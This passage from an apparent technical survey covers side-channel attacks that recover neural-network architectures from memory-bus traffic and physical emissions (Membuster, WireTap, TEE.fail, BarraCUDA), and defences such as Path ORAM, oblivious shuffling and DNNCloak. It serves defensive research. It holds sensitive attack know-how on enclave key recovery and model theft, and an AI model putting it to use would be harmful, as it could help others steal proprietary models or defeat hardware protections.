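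Caches are a harder problem for recovering a CNN because they hide some of the memory traffic, as they do on a GPU. The processor tested in Membuster had a nine-megabyte cache. At four bytes per value, AlexNet's 27×27×96 feature map is only 280 kilobytes, so the processor might write it and read it back without using the memory bus. The 37.7 million weights of the first fully connected layer are about 151 megabytes and would have to come from memory. An observer might therefore see most of the large weight arrays but miss the read-after-write dependencies between layers.

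Those weights would also exceed the 93.5 megabytes that the enclave could protect at once. The operating system would have to swap data in and out, and Lee, Jung and colleagues found that swapping hides most memory accesses. They changed the driver to prevent swapping and to make the target's data compete for space in the cache, but their targets were much smaller than AlexNet.

### Cheaper equipment and encrypted data

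Two attacks from 2025, WireTap and TEE.fail, used much cheaper equipment. WireTap's device can be assembled from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, while The Hacker News (2025) puts the whole set-up at about $1,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports a cost below $1,000 for an attack on DDR5, the newer memory in current servers.

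| Attack | Memory | Information used | Equipment cost | What the researchers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membuster | DDR4 | Addresses, request types and timing | $6,500–8,000 a month, or $170,000 to buy | Words from documents and emails |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Ciphertext | About $1,000 or less | Attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Ciphertext | Less than $1,000 | Attestation keys and other private keys |

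WireTap and TEE.fail exploit a weakness in memory encryption. The servers they attack use a deterministic form of AES instead of counter mode, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Chuang and colleagues link this choice to Intel's effort to increase the amount of memory it could encrypt from 512 megabytes to one terabyte.

When a processor signs an attestation, it fills a table with calculated values and uses successive pieces of a secret number to choose entries from it. TEE.fail recorded the ciphertext of each entry as the processor filled the table, then matched later ciphertexts against this list. Each match revealed another piece of the secret number, and a single signing operation was enough to recover the key.

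The same approach worked on an AMD server running constant-time signing code, designed so that its timing and sequence of addresses do not depend on the key. A trace of addresses alone should therefore not have revealed the key. An attacker recovering a CNN's architecture, by contrast, needs the addresses and can ignore the ciphertext.

TEE.fail matters for architecture recovery mainly because it shows that cheap equipment can follow traffic on a modern memory bus. But the equipment could monitor only one memory channel, and Intel enables these protections only on systems with at least eight DDR5 modules, or 16 channels. Chuang and colleagues modified the operating system to move the data they wanted onto the monitored channel, and forced the processor to fetch it from memory instead of its cache.

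An observer who monitors only one channel might still learn a good deal about a CNN. If the processor spread a feature map evenly over 16 channels, each would carry a sixteenth of its blocks. VGG-16's first feature map fills 50,176 blocks at one byte per value, so the observer would count 3,136 blocks and multiply by 16. If the blocks were assigned to channels in a regular pattern, her estimate would be within about 16 blocks, or one kilobyte in 3.2 megabytes. This assumes that every access reaches the bus and that she can record the network's whole run, which is harder than catching a few chosen accesses.

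Chuang and colleagues call the earlier $170,000 estimate "vastly overestimated". They have good evidence for this in the case of an attack on a few keys. The comparison is less fair for a long recording of addresses, the purpose of the expensive recorder. Membuster also listed the much cheaper rentals.

The Hacker News reports an even lower price, under $50, for the device used in a third attack, Battering RAM. The device redirects memory requests so that an attacker can read and change protected data. It does not record memory traffic, so its price is weak evidence of the cost of collecting a memory trace.

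An attacker with stolen attestation keys could copy a network more directly. Chuang and colleagues used such keys to make a computer without TEE protection appear protected, and also passed off an attestation from another machine's NVIDIA GPU as their own. One of the applications they attacked was an interface to a large language model. If a developer sent a private model to such a computer, the attacker could copy its architecture and weights without inferring anything from a trace.

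### Where the memory sits

The Membuster and TEE.fail experiments used memory modules that plug into sockets, as in most servers and desktop computers. Small devices such as cameras and drones often have memory chips soldered to the circuit board. Their signals still travel outside the processor, but an attacker cannot insert a device between a module and its socket. The experiments don't show how much harder soldering makes the attack.

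Many data-centre GPUs have their memory in the same package as the processor. NVIDIA describes its H100 as a GPU chip and 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in a single package. AlexNet or VGG-16 would fit in that memory many times over, so the GPU could write and read every feature map without sending it across the circuit board.

An article in ACM Queue explains that the H100 can process data at full speed in a protected region of this memory. The unofficial notes in ksayid's *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing* state that data there are unencrypted and that the protections do not cover an attacker who opens the package to probe it. Anyone who did this without destroying the chip could read the weights as well as the addresses.

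Some newer GPUs, including NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, have external memory. NVIDIA states in the release notes for this model that the GPU encrypts its transactions with that memory when confidential computing is on. This protects the data, but the addresses may still be visible. Lee, Jung and colleagues point out that standard DRAM interfaces do not support encrypted addresses and that adding decryption circuits to the memory could be expensive.

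An observer learns much less from a network that fits entirely on the chip. After the accelerator loads the weights, only the input and the final output need to cross the bus. Loading might still reveal the total number of weights, or the number in each layer if the accelerator loads the layers separately. But the trace would contain no intermediate feature maps, so the attacker could not use their sizes to solve for the layer dimensions.

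### What vendors promise

Processor makers do not claim to stop attacks on the memory bus. In its response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel says its server memory encryption offers "limited confidentiality protection" against attackers with physical access, and no protection against someone who alters or replays data. Intel therefore considers both attacks outside its scope of protection and does not plan to list them in the public register of vulnerabilities. Intel's October 2025 announcement, *TEE.fail*, takes the same position on DDR5.

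Intel recommends an integrity feature on some newer processors as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Like other integrity checks, it does not hide memory addresses. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also puts physical attacks out of scope and says the company plans no mitigation. None of these statements mentions access patterns.

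*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that confidential computing on these GPUs requires an Intel or AMD processor with its own trusted execution environment. It also describes a protocol that encrypts data on the link between the processor and the GPU to protect it against physical attacks. Someone watching that link could see when a model was being loaded, but not the traffic between its layers, which would stay in the GPU's own memory.

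*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reports that the processor and GPU encrypt the contents of certain control messages but leave details about the message queues on the processor's side readable. These details do not record the network's memory accesses, so they would not by themselves reveal the size of each layer.

On the H100, NVIDIA also turns off all performance counters in confidential mode to keep attackers from using them as a side channel. This should block the kind of measurements that Hu and colleagues made on an older GPU. But outside researchers can check only some of NVIDIA's claims. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reconstructs the design from scattered documents and experiments because only one component, a driver module, is open source.

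After learning of TEE.fail, some services began verifying that their hardware was in a secure data centre. Chuang and colleagues describe this as one way to keep secrets off machines that an attacker controls. This check cannot help a company that sells a camera with a private neural network inside, because the customer must have the device.

### Power and electromagnetic measurements

Researchers testing commercial neural accelerators have mostly measured power use or electromagnetic emissions instead of memory traffic. Gupta and colleagues attacked NVDLA, NVIDIA's open-source accelerator design, which the company also uses in its Jetson Xavier products. They trained neural networks to recognise layer types and settings from power measurements and timing. On LeNet, they recovered settings such as filter width and the number of outputs with more than 95% accuracy.

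Gupta and colleagues ran the smallest version of NVDLA, a commercial accelerator design, on a research board for side-channel tests rather than on a commercial chip. The setup was realistic in other ways, because the board ran Linux in the background, and Linux and the accelerator shared external DRAM. An observer of the memory bus would have had to separate the accelerator's traffic from Linux's. They gave the accelerator its own region of memory, which would have made that easier.

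Three of the reviewed attacks involved the Intel Neural Compute Stick, a small commercial accelerator. One used running time to identify which known network was in use. In another, researchers found some correlation between electromagnetic emissions and the weights, but could not fully recover the weights or clearly separate the network's execution from the rest of the signal. In the third, researchers froze the memory of an attached Raspberry Pi computer to try to recover the model from the memory's contents rather than from the pattern of accesses.

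*SoK: Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024) compared 27 attacks based on physical measurements. Sixteen recovered some part of an architecture. Five of these ranked candidates from a list of known networks, which would not identify an unfamiliar design, and only two recovered the filter size. Most of the others found the types and number of layers. Memory traces would provide more of the dimensions if an attacker could record them, but the review excludes access patterns, which it classes as a "logical" side channel.

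The physical attacks also assume that the attacker has an identical device to practise on and that the target has no countermeasures. Horváth and colleagues tested the attacks' practical limits on a commercial accelerator from Xilinx. They could relax some assumptions about architecture recovery, but this left more possible designs to search. In simulations of weight recovery, errors in one layer spread to later layers and made the existing methods inefficient.

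Google's Edge TPU, an accelerator for small devices, has also been the subject of physical measurements. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *No TPU Left Behind*, tested whether its signals depend on the data it processes. They compared recordings made with one fixed input and recordings made with random inputs:

$$t = \frac{\mu_f - \mu_r}{\sqrt{\sigma_f^2/N_f + \sigma_r^2/N_r}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average signal, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $N$ the number of recordings, with $f$ for the fixed input and $r$ for random inputs. By convention, a score above 4.5 or below −4.5 indicates leakage. Quadrupling the number of recordings would double the score if the averages and variances stayed the same, so a high score does not show how easily an attacker could recover a network.

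Kurian and colleagues used this test to evaluate a defence that switches between several versions of each layer's weights. With the defence, most of a network scored below 4.5, and accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. They assume an attacker who already knows the layer settings and wants the weights, so the experiment does not measure how well the Edge TPU hides an architecture.

Physical measurements can reveal weights even when a vendor has tried to protect its design. Kurian and colleagues cite a successful attack on an encrypted accelerator design from AMD-Xilinx, and another that recovered weights from EfficientNet, an image classifier, on an NVIDIA Jetson GPU. Mohammadi and colleagues describe BarraCUDA, which recovered convolutional weights from the electromagnetic emissions of NVIDIA GPUs. An attacker with access to such a device may therefore not need to tap its memory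 bus.

### Known thefts

Outside research, there is no publicly documented case of anyone stealing a neural network by observing memory traffic. Mohammadi and colleagues illustrate the risk to intellectual property with the suspicion that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, copied OpenAI's models. That suspicion did not concern memory traffic, and they say that no one has confirmed definitive evidence of theft.

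The absence of known cases is weak evidence either way. An attacker who owns the device can record its memory accesses in private, and Lee, Jung and colleagues found that Membuster did not detectably interfere with the target program. A company might also struggle to prove that a competitor had copied an architecture rather than designed something similar. But thieves may have ignored this method because many products use public architectures and copying an unprotected model file gives them the weights as well.

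## What oblivious memory access guarantees and costs

A defence against this attack has to make different architectures look the same on the memory bus. The owner of a network first chooses a protected class, the set of architectures that an observer should not be able to tell apart. They all have the same input and output dimensions, because the attacker already knows those. For any two architectures $a$ and $b$ in the class, and any practical test $D$ that returns 0 or 1 for a trace, the defence must ensure that

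$$\left|\Pr[D(T_a) = 1] - \Pr[D(T_b) = 1]\right| \le \varepsilon$$

where $T_a$ and $T_b$ are the traces of the two networks and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number. A test could use the addresses, whether each access is a read or a write, the number of accesses or their timing, so the traces have to match in all four.

An attacker who owns the device can record many runs. If each run uses fresh randomness, $q$ recordings raise the limit on her advantage from $\varepsilon$ to $q\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 2^{-60}$, the limit after a million recordings is only about $2^{-40}$.

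*Revisiting Definitional Foundations of Oblivious RAM for Secure Processor Implementations* (Haider, Khan and van Dijk, 2017) divides the leakage into three channels: the addresses, the time of each access and the total running time. Each channel needs its own countermeasure. Oblivious RAM (ORAM), which makes the sequence of addresses independent of the program's real accesses, protects only the addresses.

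### How a tree hides the addresses

Oded Goldreich and Rafail Ostrovsky introduced ORAM to protect software from piracy. Komargodski and Lin note in *A Logarithmic Lower Bound for Oblivious RAM (for all parameters)* that the simplest version scans the entire memory for every request. The two-layer example makes 206 requests to 174 addresses, so it would need 206 × 174 = 35,844 reads. If the chip also rewrote every address during each scan to hide which requests were writes, it would need as many writes.

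*Path ORAM* (Stefanov, van Dijk and colleagues, 2012) presents a scheme with much lower overhead. It arranges the external memory as a binary tree of buckets, each with room for a few blocks of data. A controller on the trusted chip assigns every block to a random leaf and records the assignments in a position map. A block can be in any bucket on the path from the root to its leaf, or in the stash, a small overflow area on the chip. The controller fills empty spaces with dummy blocks and encrypts every block afresh before writing it, so an observer can't tell real blocks from dummies.

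Suppose a tree holds 16 blocks, the values at addresses 37 to 52 in the example. It has eight leaves, numbered 0 to 7, and four levels of buckets with room for four blocks each. The position map assigns address 37 to leaf 5. When the first layer writes a value to address 37, the controller does the following:

1. It looks up leaf 5 and assigns address 37 to a new random leaf, say leaf 2.
2. It reads all four buckets on the path to leaf 5, or 16 blocks, into the stash.
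3. It replaces the old value of address 37 with the new one.
4. It writes the four buckets back, placing each block as close to the leaves as its assignment allows.

The paths to leaves 5 and 2 share only the root, so the controller puts the block at the root or keeps it in the stash. When the second layer reads address 37, the controller looks up leaf 2, assigns the block another random leaf, and reads and rewrites the path to leaf 2.

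The observer sees an access to path 5 and, later, an access to path 2. She can't link them, because the controller chose each leaf at random and had not revealed it before. The two leaves would match one time in eight, as would the leaves of two unrelated requests. She also can't distinguish reads from writes, since the controller reads and rewrites a path for both.

Without the new assignment in the first step, both requests would use path 5, and the read-after-write dependency would still be visible.

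### The cost for a million addresses

With $N$ blocks of data and $Z$ blocks per bucket, Path ORAM transfers about $2Z\log_2 N$ blocks per request. Stefanov and colleagues found that $Z = 4$ works in practice. For $N = 2^{20}$, or about a million blocks, that means transferring about 2 × 4 × 20 = 160 blocks per request. Their formal proof uses $Z = 5$, which raises the number to 200.

A million 64-byte blocks hold 67 megabytes, enough for AlexNet at one byte per value. Reading every block once would normally transfer that amount, but with Path ORAM it would transfer 10.7 gigabytes. On a bus that carries 20 gigabytes a second, the time would increase from about 3 milliseconds to more than half a second per image. The tree would also take up about 268 megabytes of memory, four times as much as the data.

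The stash can be small. Stefanov and colleagues bound the probability that it holds more than $R$ blocks after a request by $14 \times 0.6002^R$, which is less than one in $10^{21}$ for $R = 100$.

The position map is a bigger problem, because a million 19-bit leaf numbers take up about 2.5 megabytes on the chip. The controller can instead store the map in a second, smaller ORAM. With 64-byte blocks, the second ORAM would reduce the map on the chip to about 76 kilobytes but add 128 block transfers to each request, for a total of 288. Smaller blocks in the second ORAM would reduce this extra traffic.

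### The logarithmic lower bound

Goldreich and Ostrovsky proved that the overhead of an ORAM must grow at least in proportion to $\log N$. Boyle and Naor (2015), in *Is There an Oblivious RAM Lower Bound?*, pointed out that this proof applies only to schemes that both move blocks around without encoding them in more elaborate ways and remain secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

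Larsen and Nielsen, in *Yes, There is an Oblivious RAM Lower Bound!*, removed both restrictions for online schemes, which handle requests as they arrive. If each of the $N$ blocks has $r$ bits and the chip has $m$ bits of private memory, then

$$\text{overhead} = \Omega\!\left(\log\frac{Nr}{m}\right)$$

The symbol $\Omega$ means "at least, up to a constant factor". When the private memory is small, this simplifies to $\Omega(\log N)$.

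The proof considers how data must move through memory over time. Suppose a program makes four writes, then four reads of the same data. Unless the data fit on the chip, the second half of the run must access memory locations last used in the first half. An observer can count these accesses, so a secure ORAM must produce about as many for any other sequence of eight requests.

The same argument applies within each half of the run, then within each quarter, and so on. Every access counts at only one of these levels, and there are about $\log_2 M$ levels for $M$ requests. The total is therefore proportional to $M \log M$, or $\log M$ per request. The sequence used in the proof resembles the accesses of a convolutional network, which writes a whole feature map and then reads it back.

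Larsen and Nielsen assume that the observer can see where one request ends and the next begins, which may not be visible in a continuous stream of traffic. *Stronger Lower Bounds for Online ORAM* (Hubáček, Koucký and colleagues, 2019) extends their result to an observer who cannot see those boundaries.

The bound leaves the constant factor open, and a large on-chip buffer makes the logarithm smaller, so the bound does not rule out a neural network defence that makes fewer than 20 accesses per request. With 67 megabytes of data and four megabytes of private memory, $Nr/m$ is about 16 and its logarithm is 4. The bound also assumes that the external memory stores data but does no computation.

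The online condition may matter most for an accelerator. A network's full schedule is usually available at compile time, so the accelerator could use an offline scheme, which receives all requests in advance. Komargodski and Lin show that the gap between offline and online schemes can be large when each memory cell and the private memory can hold several of the program's values. For certain sizes, an offline scheme needs less than one memory access per request on average, while every online scheme needs at least on the order of $\log N / \log\log N$. They do not discuss neural networks, and their result concerns very large memories, so it doesn't provide a ready-made defence.

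Nobody has proved that all offline schemes must have logarithmic overhead. Boyle and Naor found that such a proof would settle a long-standing question about the size of circuits that sort data.

### Why hiding the addresses is not enough

Stefanov and colleagues guarantee only that request sequences of the same length look alike, and they leave timing out of their analysis. Both length and timing can reveal an architecture.

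In the two-layer example, a suitable Path ORAM tree for 174 addresses would transfer 64 blocks per request. If the accelerator paused between layers, the observer would see 5,504 transfers, a pause, and then 7,680 more. Dividing by 64 gives 86 requests for the first layer and 120 for the second. She knows that the input has 36 values, so the first layer must have 50 weights and outputs in total.

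Suppose she also knows that the layers use a stride of 1, with no padding or pooling. With $D$ filters of width $F$, the first layer must satisfy

$$D\left(F^2 + (7-F)^2\right) = 50$$

The only solutions for the first layer are either two 3×3 filters or two 4×4 filters. Only the 3×3 filters allow a whole-number solution for the second layer's 120 requests, which is four 3×3×2 filters. The observer has therefore recovered the entire architecture without learning any real addresses.

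The controller can hide the pauses by making ORAM accesses at fixed intervals, with a dummy access whenever the accelerator needs no data. Haider and colleagues point out that information then leaks through the total running time instead, which is still longer for a larger network.

They also describe a deliberately useless "bogus ORAM" that pads every possible sequence of accesses to a different length. It meets Goldreich and Ostrovsky's definition for finite sequences, which only compares traces with the same distribution of lengths, even though the length alone identifies the original sequence. Using ORAM is therefore little evidence that a defence is secure unless the defence also controls the length.

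### Padding to the largest network

To hide the length, the device must keep making dummy accesses until every network in the class would have finished. Suppose the class contains three networks that share a tree of about a million addresses, and each Path ORAM request transfers 160 blocks.

| Network | Real requests | Requests after padding | Increase from padding | Block transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
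| Small | 1 million | 20 million | 20 times | 3.2 billion |
| Medium | 4 million | 20 million | 5 times | 3.2 billion |
| Large | 20 million | 20 million | None | 3.2 billion |

Without any protection, the small network would need one million transfers, so protection increases its total traffic by a factor of 3,200. Removing the large network from the class would reduce the padded length to four million requests and cut traffic for each remaining network by four-fifths. The tree must also be big enough for the largest network, because the observer can see the tree's size.

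The table's figures assume that the accelerator always has a request ready. In practice, it sometimes computes without needing new data, and the controller fills those intervals with dummy accesses. The common length must therefore cover the slowest network's full running time. Path ORAM can also add dummy accesses of its own, as in a version Haider and colleagues describe, which stops serving real requests when the stash is full and makes dummy accesses to empty it. The padding must also allow for this variation.

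A company that sells one network can keep the padding low by choosing a class in which its own network is the largest. The trace then reveals an upper limit on the network's size, but not which architecture within that limit is running.

Allowing several lengths adds fewer requests. If the device rounds up to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 million requests, the small and medium networks need no extra requests and the large one makes 32 million in total. Six possible lengths reveal at most $\log_2 6$, or about 2.6, bits of information. Haider and colleagues describe limiting this leakage to a few bits as an alternative to eliminating it. But an attacker who knows that the device runs one of these three networks can still identify which one, because each has a different length after rounding.

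### Oblivious shuffling

An ORAM moves a block every time the program requests it, while an oblivious shuffle rearranges a whole array at once, without its memory accesses revealing the new order. *The Melbourne Shuffle* (Ohrimenko, Goodrich and colleagues, 2014) defines the shuffle's security with a game. An attacker chooses two arrays of the same length and a new order for each, then watches the device shuffle one of them. The shuffle is oblivious if the attacker's chance of identifying which array was shuffled is not noticeably better than one half.

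The simplest method is to read the entire array onto the chip and write it back in a new order. For four values, the trace always shows reads from addresses 1, 2, 3 and 4, followed by writes to the same addresses in the same sequence, whichever of the 24 possible orders the chip chose. The chip must encrypt each value afresh, or the observer could recognise the old ciphertext in its new position.

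This takes only two transfers per value, but the private memory must hold the whole array. A chip with that much space could often keep the data there and avoid external memory.

The Melbourne shuffle needs much less private memory. Suppose it rearranges 16 values, divided into four buckets of four. The chip reads one bucket, groups its values by destination bucket, and writes a batch of exactly two items to each of four temporary buckets. If a batch has fewer than two values, the chip fills it with dummies. After processing all four input buckets, the chip reads the temporary buckets one at a time, removes the dummies, puts the four real values in order and writes them out. It never holds more than eight items at once, and the addresses and batch sizes are always the same.

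The method fails if more than two values from one bucket have the same destination. This would happen if the chip used it to keep the array in its original order, because all four values in a bucket would return to that bucket. The chip therefore shuffles twice, first into a random order and then into the required order. At realistic sizes, with larger batches, failure is extremely unlikely.

An optimised version uses two rounds of distribution instead of one. Its private memory grows in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$ and its total work in proportion to $N$. For a million blocks, $\sqrt{N}$ is 1,024. If the temporary arrays are three times the size of the original data, the chip needs space for 3,072 blocks, or about 197 kilobytes. Both passes together take 28 transfers per block, counting reads and writes. A standard probability bound puts the chance of failure below one in a trillion.

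The chip can calculate each new address from a short secret key, so it doesn't need a position map for the whole array either. Che and Wang object that tracking a shuffle requires a huge mapping table, but a keyed calculation avoids this. If the chip shuffles overlapping regions, though, it has to track which key applies to each address.

### Why a shuffle suits a neural network

A shuffle protects each value for only one read, because if the program reads the value again before another shuffle, the observer sees the same address twice. A general-purpose program might return to any address at any time, so it needs an ORAM or frequent shuffles. But an accelerator with enough buffer space reads each input and weight only once per layer.

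Liu and colleagues use this difference to compare the costs. Reading every item in an array once takes at least on the order of $N \log N$ accesses through an online ORAM, but only on the order of $N$ with a Melbourne shuffle followed by one ordinary read of each item. In the million-block example, Path ORAM takes 160 transfers per block and the shuffle takes 29. If the data doubled, Path ORAM would take 168 and the shuffle would still take 29.

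This saving weakens the guarantee. Liu and colleagues assume that an observer can recognise the shuffle by its fixed pattern, see which addresses it covers, and tell whether later accesses fall inside that region. The observer can also tell whether each ordinary access after the shuffle is a read or a write.

Suppose the accelerator in the two-layer example shuffled only addresses 37 to 68, when the first layer finished. The observer could no longer match each write with a later read of the same value. But she would still see 32 writes, a shuffle of the same 32 addresses and 32 reads from them. The shuffle would mark the layer boundary and confirm the size of the feature map.

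Che and Wang argue that shuffling cannot hide read-after-write dependencies. This is true of a single shuffle before the network runs, but reshuffling between layers breaks the link between each value's write and its later read. The writes as a group can still be linked to the reads as a group unless the region also contains other data. Liu and colleagues therefore add unrelated addresses and dummy accesses, and choose a random starting point near the boundary. The strength of their defence depends on these additions as well as on the shuffle.

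### Encrypting the addresses

The extra traffic is necessary because ordinary DRAM must receive addresses unencrypted. *InvisiMem* (Aga and Narayanasamy, 2017) proposes smart memory, which can do some computation and receives requests as packets. The processor sends encrypted packets, and a trusted logic layer inside the memory handles the cryptography. ObfusMem also puts encryption circuits in the memory and treats the memory as trusted.

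The encryption has to change with every request, or the write to address 37 and the later read would carry the same ciphertext.

Each request needs one encrypted packet instead of 160 block transfers. The logarithmic bound does not apply, because the memory is no longer passive and the observer cannot see which location it uses. She can still count and time the packets, and a write packet may be longer than a read packet. The designer therefore has to pad the packets' length, number and timing. In the three-network example, this would take 20 million packets instead of 3.2 billion block transfers.

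In exchange, the network's owner has to trust the memory's maker and its logic layer, and assume that nobody can tap the connections inside the package. The processor must also check that the memory module is genuine, because a customer could otherwise substitute one that recorded every decrypted address.

Fakhrzadehgan, Ramrakhyani and colleagues (2023) criticise authenticated links between processor and memory on similar grounds. They object that these designs assume fully trusted modules, require fundamental changes to the memory system and exist only for packet-based memory, which has a very small market. A company that builds cameras with standard DDR memory could not add this protection through a software update.

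## Experiments on cheaper defences

Several research teams have tried to hide a network's architecture on ordinary DRAM with much less overhead than ORAM, by disguising only the parts of the memory trace that the attack uses. None has proved that two architectures would produce indistinguishable traces, so the evidence for their defences is experimental. The hardest test is an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works and changes her method to suit it.

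### Shuffling around the layer boundaries

Liu and colleagues perform an oblivious shuffle at each boundary between layers, so a network with eight layers needs seven shuffles. To save time, they shuffle only the addresses that the accelerator uses close to the boundary, up to a limit that was between 64 and 512 addresses in their experiments.

Suppose the limit is 512 and a new layer starts at the 10,000th memory access. The device picks a random point in the 512 accesses before the boundary, say the 9,700th, shuffles the addresses it will use from there to the 10,212th, and adds some unrelated addresses. The attacker can recognise a shuffle and see which addresses it covers, so she knows that the boundary lies between those two accesses, but not exactly where.

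Two further measures make the trace harder to interpret. The compiler randomises the memory layout once, so an array no longer occupies neighbouring addresses. The device also makes dummy accesses within each window, so it reads and writes every shuffled address once.

Liu and colleagues then adapted the original attack to this defence. Without dummy accesses, the numbers of reads $r$ and writes $w$ in a layer give exact data sizes. With them, the attacker has only upper limits:

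$$r \ge z^{in} + z^{f}, \qquad w \ge z^{out}$$

The modified attack tries every possible pair of start and end points for a layer, lists the data sizes that fit these limits, and solves the layer equations for each combination.

The number of candidate architectures for each of the four small networks, between one and eight without the defence, grew exponentially with the size of the shuffle. The vertical axes of the published charts extend to $10^8$ candidates for the four-layer network and $10^{20}$ for the eight-layer one. The overhead in memory accesses varied widely.

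| Addresses per shuffle | Average overhead | Five-layer network | Eight-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.5% | 9.3% | 1.8% |
| 128 | 11.2% | 26.4% | 3.1% |
| 256 | 16.6% | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| 512 | 39.3% | 87.6% | 17.4% |

Most of this cost comes from the shuffles. Without dummy accesses, the average for 512 addresses would still be 37.7%.

### What the boundary shuffle leaves visible

The defence adds less overhead to larger networks because each shuffle covers, and therefore hides, a smaller share of the layer. AlexNet's second layer writes 43,264 values, and a shuffle of 512 addresses would cover about 1% of them. The other values would stay at the same addresses, where an observer could see the accelerator write them in one layer and read them in the next.

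Shuffling therefore hides the dependencies for the few hundred addresses around the boundary, but Che and Wang's objection that it leaves them visible holds for nearly all the rest. The attacker can also count the layers by counting the shuffles.

In the modified attack, Liu and colleagues let the attacker set only upper limits on the data sizes when the device uses all three measures, but the attacker could also set a lower limit on the size of a layer's output. The dummy accesses occur only inside the windows, and randomising the layout does not disguise a write as a read. Every address written outside the windows must therefore be real, so the output is at least as large as the number of these addresses. A layer's output can extend into two windows, one at each end, so with 512-address shuffles the upper and lower limits are at most 1,024 values apart.

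The defence adds little uncertainty about the shape of a large layer. VGG-16's second layer writes 802,816 values after pooling. If the attacker assumes a width of at least 28 and a depth that is a multiple of 64, only three shapes fall within the limits: 112×112×64, 56×56×256 and 28×28×1,024. All three contain exactly 802,816 values, so she has the same choices as without the defence. An unusual network might violate her assumptions, but most well-known CNNs would not.

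Repeated recordings could narrow the limits further if the device picks a new random window on each run, because every window contains the same boundary. With 100 recordings of a 512-access window, the latest window would start about five accesses before the boundary on average. Using the same window every time would prevent this. The experiments do not test this weakness because the modified attack analyses a single trace.

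Shrivastava and Sarangi raise a different objection to the dummy accesses, which is that an attacker can discard any writes the next layer does not read. In their example, based on a reduced version of VGG-16's first layer, the accelerator makes 1,568 real writes and 784 dummy ones, and the next layer reads only the real data. This is a good objection to dummy writes in general, but it does not quite fit Liu and colleagues' design, which pairs reads with writes and reshuffles the addresses at the next boundary.

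### Splitting layers and keeping data on the chip

Che and Wang designed DNNCloak to hide four cues: read-after-write dependencies, memory footprints, access rates and the addresses of the filters.

To disguise the dependencies, the accelerator divides each convolutional layer into pieces. In a two-piece example, it processes half the input and writes half the output. It then reads the other half of the input and the output it just wrote, although the calculation does not require that output. This extra read looks like the start of a new layer.

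DNNCloak hides the footprints by keeping a random portion of each feature map in a reserved buffer of 16 or 32 kilobytes. A VGG-16 feature map takes up between one and six megabytes in Che and Wang's tests, so the buffer would hide very little of a whole layer. If the accelerator splits the layer into 32 pieces, each piece takes up only about 32 to 192 kilobytes, and the buffer can hide a much larger share of it.

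Dummy accesses raise the access rate during pooling to match the rate during convolution. Finally, a keyed function scrambles the addresses so that the filters no longer occupy a recognisable region.

Che and Wang tested the security of the design on AlexNet.

| Average pieces per layer | Possible structures | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Not split | 24 | 57.30% |
| 8 | 5.53 × 10⁸ | 43.56% |
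| 16 | 8.94 × 10¹⁰ | 11.56% |
| 32 | 1.28 × 10¹³ | 0.91% |

The large numbers match a simple formula. If the accelerator splits each of AlexNet's eight layers into $R$ pieces, the observer sees $8R$ apparent layers. To reconstruct the original sequence, she has to divide them into eight consecutive groups, which means choosing seven of the $8R - 1$ boundaries:

$$\binom{8R-1}{7}$$

For $R = 32$, this gives $1.28 \times 10^{13}$. The 24 in the first row is instead the number of possible dimensions that Hua, Zhang and Suh found for AlexNet's layers.

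The formula applies to an attacker who knows there are eight layers but has no information about which boundaries are real. It also includes AlexNet's three fully connected layers, although Che and Wang describe only how to split convolutional ones. If only the five convolutional layers are split, it gives about 26 million groupings.

An adaptive attacker might be able to find the real layer boundaries without guessing. To save memory traffic, the accelerator keeps a layer's filters on the chip while it works through the pieces, so it loads new weights only when a real layer begins. Scrambling hides where the weights are stored, but the attacker can still recognise weight reads because they go to addresses the accelerator has never written. A burst of these reads would mark a real boundary. If the filters did not fit on the chip, the accelerator would have to fetch them again for each piece,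 and the repeated addresses would show which pieces belonged together.

The retraining results are also less reassuring than they look, because they apply only to an attacker who doesn't know about the splitting. Such an attacker would treat every piece as a separate layer and train the resulting network, which reached 0.91% accuracy, no better than guessing among the test's 100 image categories.

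Random buffering has a weakness similar to that of random shuffle windows. If the accelerator chooses a new portion to buffer on each run, an attacker can repeat the run and keep the largest footprint she sees, which will approach the true size.

Shrivastava and Sarangi describe another way to find the false dependencies. When DNNCloak reads an earlier piece's output and writes it back unchanged, an observer can notice this if the encryption always turns the same value into the same ciphertext. Counter-mode encryption would block this method but would not hide the weight reads or the largest footprint.

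### How memory cycles fell to 86% of the baseline

Che and Wang report that DNNCloak needs only 86% as many memory cycles as an unprotected accelerator. Its splitting, buffering and dummy accesses together increased memory cycles by 26% on average, but a separate step that compresses the weights more than offset the increase.

In Che and Wang's tests, the nine weights in each 3×3 slice of a filter take up 72 bytes, so the accelerator has to fetch two 64-byte blocks. They set the smallest 40% of the weights to zero and do not store them. They then randomly reorder the remaining weights and add a short encrypted record of where each belongs. If more than two of the nine weights are zero, the remaining weights and the record fit in one block. This reduced VGG-16's memory cycles by 32% and its accuracy by less than 0.1%.

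In the final results, VGG-16 and VGG-19 took 73% and 69% of the baseline cycles, while AlexNet and LeNet, which mainly use larger filters, took 102% and 108%. The 86% figure is the average of all four.

The baseline network was not compressed, so the comparison combines the slowdown from hiding the architecture with the speedup from smaller weights. Dividing 0.86 by 1.26 suggests that compressing the network without hiding its architecture would take about 68% of the baseline cycles, so the protection still adds roughly a quarter to the memory's running time.

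The saving also depends on each weight taking eight bytes. Many accelerators use one byte per weight, so the nine weights would occupy only nine bytes, with no second block to eliminate. Che and Wang recorded memory accesses from a program on an ordinary processor and replayed them in a memory simulator, so they did not measure the saving on an accelerator.

### Disguising the network in software

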